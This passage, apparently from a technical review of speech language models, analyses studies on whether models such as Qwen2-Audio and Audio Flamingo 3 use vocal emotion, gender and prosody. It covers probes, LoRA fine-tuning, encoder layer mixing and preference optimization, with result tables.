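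| 10 to 21 | 37.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| All | 18.2 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |

*Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) points out that a model that follows text less often may just be switching to other wrong answers rather than using the sound better. For emotion, the true label appeared in half the descriptions, far more often than guessing among eight emotions would produce. Gender has only two labels, so a split of 56.7 to 43.3 percent is compatible with guessing. The samples are also small, about 24 emotion items and 30 gender items, judging by the width of the confidence intervals.

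Two controls make it unlikely that the block simply damaged the model. When the written claim was true, blocking layers 10 to 21 raised accuracy from 76.7 to 90.0 percent on emotion and from 93.3 to 100 percent on gender. When there was no recording, the model used the claim as well as it did without the block. The claim could still reach the answer by other routes, and it lost influence mainly when the voice contradicted it.

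The paper states that the effect appears only in free-form answers, but its multiple-choice results contradict this. Blocking every position after the claim from attending to it raised correct answers from 0 to 53.3 percent for emotion and from 6.7 to 71.7 percent for gender. The effect depends on how completely the edit cuts off the claim, and this edit is nearly the same as deleting the claim from the prompt. The resulting emotion score is about what the model achieves without a claim.

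These results suggest that Qwen2-Audio's decoder can read emotion to some extent. They don't show that it reads emotion well, because the model gets almost half the emotions wrong even without a false claim to mislead it. Both explanations may be partly right, since text can more easily outweigh a feature that the decoder reads weakly.

### Speech without an open conflict

Users rarely describe their own voice falsely, so recordings whose words are neutral or match the tone are more common. In LISTEN, Chen and colleagues found low accuracy even on neutral sentences, which have no emotional words to compete with the voice.

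Neutral words may still compete with the voice if a model treats them as evidence of a neutral mood. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) created synthetic speech that combines five tones of voice with positive, neutral and negative sentences. They asked models to name both the emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the words. When the voice was emotional and the words were neutral, Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and GPT-audio-mini got both right at most 8 percent of the time for any emotion. In most of these cases they answered "neutral" to both questions. This pattern fits a decoder that cannot detect emotion in the voice, but also one that gives neutral words more weight than the voice.

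Probes on the same recordings suggest that the models' hidden states retain much of the emotion in the voice. Probe accuracy fell from about 75 percent in the encoder to 59 percent in the last layer of Qwen2-Audio and about 67 percent in the last layers of Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Every tone occurs with every sentiment, so the probes could not succeed by using the sentiment of the words alone. The models correctly identified the emotion in the voice only 36 to 43 percent of the time. Comparing probe accuracy between clips where words and voice agree and clips where they conflict would show whether the words weaken the emotion in the hidden states.

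Errors on recordings without intelligible words are harder to explain by the words alone. Models did poorly on the laughs and sighs in LISTEN, and reversing the VoxParadox recordings raised Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy only to 38.8 percent. Reversed speech and isolated sighs are unusual inputs, however, so unfamiliarity may cause some of these errors.

Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured naturally occurring mismatches between words and voice. They rated the words and the voice of each utterance for pleasantness, arousal and dominance, and converted the distance between the two ratings into a mismatch score. GPT-audio received both the recording and its transcript. For each standard deviation increase in mismatch, its odds of naming the wrong emotion rose by a factor of 1.25 in scripted emotional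 sentences, 1.20 in online video monologues and 1.15 in the television dialogue of MELD. A factor of 1.15 would raise an error rate of 45 percent to 48.5 percent. Qwen2.5-Omni and GLM-4-Voice showed no significant effect in the monologues or the dialogue.

Even this small effect may not come from competition between words and voice. When GPT-audio received only the transcript, and so had no voice to compete with the words, the factor was still 1.22 for the monologues and 1.11 for MELD, although the MELD figure was not statistically significant. Some utterances with a mismatch may be harder to classify from their words. Adding the recording clearly changed the relationship only for the scripted sentences, where the factor rose from 0.85 with the transcript alone to 1.25 with both.

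## Can training make a model use what it already encodes?

Training can make speech LLMs answer from features of the voice that they previously ignored, and sometimes training the decoder alone is enough. This gives researchers another way to find where a feature gets lost. If they keep the encoder and projector fixed and train only the decoder, the decoder receives the same vectors as before, so any feature its answers now depend on must already have been in those vectors.

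A trained decoder is in effect a very large probe. It learns from labeled recordings to extract a feature from fixed vectors, and it may learn computations that the original decoder never performed. Success after training therefore shows that the feature can be learned from the vectors, but not whether the original decoder ignored it, represented it weakly or came close to using it.

### Training Ultravox to name emotions

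Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to train a large model. It leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and adds a small correction,

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, then A and B together have 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. The correction can change the matrix's output along at most 16 directions.

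Billa fine-tuned Ultravox's decoder on CREMA-D to choose one of six emotions, applying LoRA with r = 16 to the attention matrices. The test set had 1,002 other clips, 167 per emotion. All numbers in the table are percentages.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion named correctly | 17.3 | 61.8 |
| Emotion probe, last layer | 55.7 | 63.2 |
| Speaker probe, last layer | 13.7 | 13.5 |
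| Word probe, last layer | 99.9 | 99.4 |

Training raised the accuracy of the answers by 44.5 points and that of the probe by only 7.5. Afterward, the answers were almost as accurate as the probe at the last layer, and as accurate as the probe at the projector (62.1 percent), which the training did not change. The utilization gap nearly disappeared for this feature and this output, so the emotion information must have reached the decoder.

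The small change in the probe also suggests that the training moved emotion information from the audio positions to the last position, where the answer begins. Billa's probes average over all positions, so such a move would barely change their results. The correction affected only attention, which moves information between positions, and did not change the output layer.

Part of the gain could come simply from correcting a preference for "neutral". Before training, Ultravox gave that answer for most clips, which yields about 17 percent accuracy on a balanced test. Its scores for the six emotions may already have varied with the voice, but too little to overcome this preference. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the hidden state at the answer position, the scores of the answer options and the chosen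 token at the same step. Doing this before and after Billa's training would show whether the training taught the decoder to read emotion or mostly corrected its preference.

Billa concludes that the training objective determines which information the decoder can access, and writes that training on a text objective does not bring the same improvement. But Billa reports only a comparison between the emotion-trained model and the untrained one. Training on the same clips with shuffled emotion labels would show how much of the gain came from practice with the task format. Billa also doesn't mention using different actors for the training and test clips, so accuracy on new voices may be lower.

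### Training only some of the decoder's layers

Training only certain layers gives a more precise test. If training changes only layers 20 and above, the hidden states that enter layer 20 while the model processes the recording are the same as in the original model.

Yang and colleagues ran this experiment. Their probes for age, gender and emotion fell to near chance in the late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. They had GPT-4.1 write 1,500 requests for each of the three features, designed so that the suitable reply depends on the speaker. For example, a child who asks for help fixing a lamp should get a different reply than an adult would. Speech synthesizers read each request in two contrasting voices, and GPT-4.1 wrote a suitable reply for each voice. GPT-4.1 scored the models' replies after LoRA training, giving 1 to a reply that suited the speaker, 0 to a general reply and −1 to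 a reply that suited the wrong kind of speaker. A model that gives both voices the same reply averages about zero.

| Layers trained (of 0 to 27) | Qwen2.5-Omni: age | Gender | Emotion | Kimi-Audio: age | Gender | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .01 | .10 | .02 | −.01 | .09 | .02 |
| 0 to 6 | .93 | .95 | .35 | .92 | .88 | .46 |
| 7 to 14 | .93 | .93 | .37 | .70 | .71 | .31 |
| 0 to 14 | .96 | .95 | .46 | .92 | .97 | .62 |
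| 20 to 27 | .58 | .59 | −.08 | −.04 | −.05 | −.24 |

Training layers 20 to 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni was enough to make its replies depend on the speaker's age and gender. Both features must therefore have been available at layer 20, even though the probes could barely detect them in the late layers. This supports the suspicion that the probes, which had only 100 recordings per label, underestimated how much information about age and gender remained. The failures in Kimi-Audio are harder to interpret, because training can fail even when the information is present.

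Yang and colleagues conclude that the original training suppresses the voice from layer 7 on. But training early layers might work better even if nothing suppressed the feature, because a change in layer 3 can influence the computations of 24 later layers, while a change in layer 25 can influence only two.

The new behavior extended to requests outside the training set. The test used 70 requests, spoken in children's voices, that are safe for adults but dangerous for children. The share of suitable replies rose from 7 to 97 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4 to 99 percent in Kimi-Audio. These results come from training layers 0 to 14 with an added classifier that predicted the speaker's attributes from layer 14. The models also replied suitably to adults, so they had not simply learned to treat everyone as a child.

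Kimi-Audio generalized less well to new voices than Qwen2.5-Omni. For gender, Kimi-Audio's share of suitable replies fell from 96.5 percent on the original synthetic voices to 68.5 percent on voices absent from training, while Qwen2.5-Omni's fell from 96.5 to 92 percent. Some of Kimi-Audio's success therefore depended on particular voices rather than on gender in general.

### Adding earlier encoder layers

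A decoder cannot learn to use a feature that the encoder and projector do not pass to it. Pang and colleagues found that probes often predicted pitch, volume and speed more accurately from the middle of the encoder than from its last layer, the only layer most decoders receive. So they gave Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2-Audio access to encoder layers 5, 15, 25 and 30 as well as the last.

Their method, the Prompt-Conditioned Layer Mixer, chooses a mixture of layers to suit the question. A small text model reads the prompt, and a further network turns the result into weights a_l that add up to 1. With H_l as the output of encoder layer l and P_l as a projector for that layer, the decoder receives

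Z = Σ_l a_l · P_l(H_l)

Pang and colleagues kept the encoder frozen throughout training. They first trained the projectors and the weighting network, then fine-tuned the whole decoder on about 1.3 million examples. None of these examples came from VoxParadox, their benchmark of speakers who misdescribe their own voices. The table shows accuracy in percent on VoxParadox and on the voice-related questions in MMSU, a general test of spoken-language understanding.

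| | Audio Flamingo 3: VoxParadox | MMSU | Qwen2-Audio: VoxParadox | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.4 | 37.7 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 34.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 49.4 |
| Fine-tuning and preference optimization | 40.3 | 45.6 | 44.5 | 47.9 |
| Fine-tuning and layer mixing | 60.0 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 65.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 54.8 | 72.3 | 63.3 |

For Audio Flamingo 3 on VoxParadox, fine-tuning added 17.4 points, layer mixing another 25.2, and preference optimization 5.2. These contributions depend on the order in which the components are added, so the first gain can't simply be attributed to features that the decoder had received but not used, or the second to features that had never reached it. In a pilot experiment, Pang and colleagues gave the decoder two earlier encoder layers without fine-tuning it, and accuracy rose only to 19.8 percent, or 20.8 percent when they amplified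 one of those layers. Extra layers alone added about 3 points and fine-tuning alone 17, but together they added 43, so most of the benefit of the extra layers appeared only once the decoder had learned to use them.

The 17-point gain from fine-tuning also overstates how much the decoder learned about voices, because a model could gain about 10 points just by ignoring the speakers' false claims and guessing. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored 38.8 percent on reversed recordings, which is higher than the fine-tuned model's score.

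### How much of the apparent non-use was non-delivery?

The answer varies by feature, as the results for individual tasks show. The numbers are percentages of correct answers on VoxParadox without preference optimization.

| Task | Audio Flamingo 3: fine-tuned | With layer mixing | Qwen2-Audio: fine-tuned | With layer mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Speed | 81.0 | 63.5 | 85.5 | 95.0 |
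| Emotion | 36.5 | 55.5 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| Pitch | 23.0 | 83.0 | 36.5 | 99.5 |
| Volume | 35.0 | 54.5 | 34.5 | 97.5 |
| Intonation | 7.5 | 49.5 | 3.5 | 23.0 |

Qwen2-Audio answered 3 percent of the gender questions correctly before ordinary fine-tuning and all of them afterward. The encoder's last layer therefore contained enough information about gender to answer the questions, and the original model made errors because it did not use that information. Speed looks similar in both models.

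A model can fail a task after fine-tuning even if the feature it needs reaches the decoder. For pitch and volume, fine-tuning helped little and layer mixing helped a lot, which suggests that these features don't reach the decoder. But in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, a separate paper, Billa found that loudness was easy to predict throughout Qwen2-Audio's decoder, so it had reached the decoder in that model. Fine-tuning still failed to make the model compare loudness across three versions of a sentence, perhaps because the last encoder layer represents loudness in a form that is harder to use than in earlier layers.

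Layer mixing may also help by making the spoken words less clear to the model. The encoders in these models learned largely to recognize speech, so their earlier layers probably represent words less clearly than their last layer. The words in VoxParadox are always misleading, so any change that makes them harder to recognize should raise accuracy. This cannot be the whole explanation, because layer mixing also helped on the voice-related MMSU questions, and overall MMSU accuracy fell by only 1.4 points in Audio Flamingo 3 and rose by 2.5 in Qwen2-Audio.

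Practice with the task could explain some of the highest scores. Pang and colleagues included 20,000 training examples each of comparing pitch, volume, speed and vocal range, built from natural speech with the same procedure as the benchmark. But Audio Flamingo 3's intonation score fell from 34 to 7.5 percent, well below chance, after fine-tuning on clips labeled only "rising" or "falling". It may have learned to choose between those two answers and then picked the one the speaker claimed.

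Layer mixing adds trainable weights as well as information, so a fair control would add the same number of weights without the earlier layers. *Does a prosody-trained representation help beyond trainable fusion?* (2026) compared a speech recognizer that had an extra prosody input with a control of this kind, and the recognizer did almost no better. Yet replacing the prosody input with that of another utterance raised the word error rate by 0.42 to 1.06 points, so the recognizer was using it. For layer mixing, the control would measure the benefit of the earlier layers, and swapping their contents between recordings would show whether the answers depend on them.

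### Rewarding the right answer over a wrong one

Pang and colleagues' last step, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers. For a recording and question x, let y⁺ be the correct option and y⁻ an incorrect one. With π as the model in training and π_ref as a frozen copy from before this step, the margin is

s = log(π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)) − log(π_ref(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))

Training minimizes the average of −log σ(βs), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and β is 0.1. The margin s starts at zero and grows as the model comes to favor the correct answer more strongly than the copy does.

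This step changed only the decoder's weights, so the resulting gains of 5.2 points in Audio Flamingo 3 and 3.7 in Qwen2-Audio must come from better use of the same input. The gains are modest, and without layer mixing Qwen2-Audio's score fell slightly. DPO taught the models to prefer correct answers in general, although Pang and colleagues describe it as a way to favor answers based on sound over those implied by the words. It did not specifically penalize answers that follow misleading words, because they chose the incorrect options at random and most of their training clips came from natural speech, in which people rarely make false claims about their voices.

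### When emotion becomes more decodable but replies stay the same

In Billa's experiment, the answers improved far more than the probe did. Koduru, Alharthi and colleagues found the opposite in *Subliminal Prosody Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper. They applied LoRA to a few layers of three models and trained them to classify emotion, then probed the layers whose weights had not changed.

| Model | Average probe gain in unchanged layers | Significant change in generated replies? |
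|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 32.0 points | yes |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22.0 points | no |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 13.6 points | no |

The gains must come from layers after the first trained one, since nothing before it changed. They should spread to later layers, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives.

Qwen2.5-Omni's score for prosody-sensitive replies rose by .35 on average, although none of the training examples showed an empathetic reply. The score rose by 1.03 for happy speech and .48 for sad speech but did not change significantly for neutral speech, so the model had not just become wordier. Koduru and colleagues suggest that emotion affects replies only once it becomes decodable enough. Three models are too few to establish such a threshold, and Qwen2.5-Omni differs from the other two in many ways besides its probe gain.

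Training Audio Flamingo 3 made emotion much easier to decode in layers throughout the model, but its replies still did not change significantly. Better decodability is therefore not enough to make a model use a feature, at least in replies that the model was not trained to adapt.

### Changing the input to a frozen decoder

Kang, Jia and colleagues, in *Frozen Large Language Models Can Perceive Paralinguistic Aspects of Speech* (2025), took the reverse approach and kept the decoder, Llama 3 8B, frozen. They gave it a transcript with a written emotion label, such as "happy", and saved its reply. They then trained the speech encoder and projector until the decoder gave a similar reply from the speech recording alone. The table's first two columns are percentages for 15 emotions and styles, measured on speakers who were not in the training data. The last column is a larger language model's rating,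 from 1 to 10, of how well the replies took account of the speaker's emotion.

| Training of the encoder and projector | Probe on the decoder's input | Emotion named correctly | Rating of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech training | 25.1 | 20.5 | 4.13 |
| Replies that ignore emotion | 31.2 | 13.9 | 5.59 |
| Replies that reflect emotion | 68.2 | 41.3 | 7.56 |
| The same, plus describing and naming emotion | 78.4 | 81.5 | 7.54 |

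The last version named emotions correctly 81.5 percent of the time with a decoder that had never trained on speech. This contradicts Billa's view that the decoder's scoring rule must change. A text-trained decoder can use emotion if its input presents it in a suitable form. However, when Billa trained only Ultravox's projector on conflicts between speech and text, the model followed the text more.

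The original system probably failed largely because information in the encoder did not reach the decoder. A separate classifier that used the original encoder's inner layers reached 80.8 percent, while a linear probe on the vectors that entered the decoder reached only 25.1 percent. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss, because the classifier could give different weights to different layers and moments, whereas the probe used a simple average over time.

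The results also show that naming an emotion and responding to it are separate skills. Adding the tasks of describing and naming emotion raised naming accuracy from 41.3 to 81.5 percent but left the rating of the replies unchanged. When Kang and colleagues instead put the separate classifier's written label, which was usually correct, before the input to the second system in the table, the rating of its replies rose only from 5.59 to 5.83.

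WhisperPro, the encoder in TextPro-SLM, also changes the input, but its developers train the decoder too. As *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* describes, it produces a transcript and a prosody vector for each token. During training, an additional network reconstructs the spectrogram from the tokens and vectors. The loss adds the mean squared error of this reconstruction to the transcription error, which penalizes the encoder for discarding the sound of the voice. Linear probes recovered more from WhisperPro's vectors than from those of the original Whisper: 79 against 39 percent for the speaker, and 54 against 34 percent for emotion.

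The decoder receives the transcript and a single average of the prosody vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| | Emotion | Gender | Age | Accent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.5 | 88.6 | 64.9 | 45.1 | 64.8 |
| Prosody vectors from the original Whisper | 47.3 | 77.7 | 55.5 | 32.2 | 53.2 |
| No training on voice-related tasks | 51.8 | 28.5 | 43.6 | 16.1 | 35.0 |

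Both the better encoder and the training on voice-related tasks raised the average. But for emotion, the system without this training scored only 8.7 points below the full one, presumably because the transcripts often reveal the emotion. Gender is a clearer test because words rarely reveal it, and there the training added 60 points. A single averaged vector may be enough for such lasting properties of a voice, but it is less suited to the rise in pitch that turns "He is on the lilo" into a question, and none of the four tasks tests intonation.

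### Does learning to speak help a model listen?

*Heard but Not Heeded*, which compared speaking styles in three speech LLMs, attributes Qwen2.5-Omni's better descriptions of tone to its training in generating speech. This is plausible because a model that must reply in a suitable voice benefits from tracking the user's tone, whereas a model that only writes text can often do without it. WhisperPro offers indirect support, because training it to reconstruct sound made the voice easier to decode and improved the answers. But that training also included more transcription, and reconstructing a recording is a different task from speaking a reply.

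Other results are evidence against a general benefit from learning to generate speech. Chroma generates speech but describes tone poorly. GLM-4-Voice also generates speech, but it averaged 24.5 percent on the four voice-related tasks above, while Qwen2-Audio, which outputs only text, averaged 41.3 percent. Some of GLM-4-Voice's errors may come from answers in the wrong format, since it scored only 23.9 percent on gender. Qwen2.5-Omni answered only 8 percent of the VoxParadox questions correctly, compared with 15 percent for Qwen2-Audio. Its replies also hardly varied with the speaker's age or emotion before Yang and colleagues trained it.

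Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio also differ in other ways, so a fair test would train two copies of one model on the same recordings and written replies, but train only one copy to also speak its replies in a tone that suits the user. If that copy then described the tone of neutrally worded sentences better than the other, the difference would be due to learning to speak.
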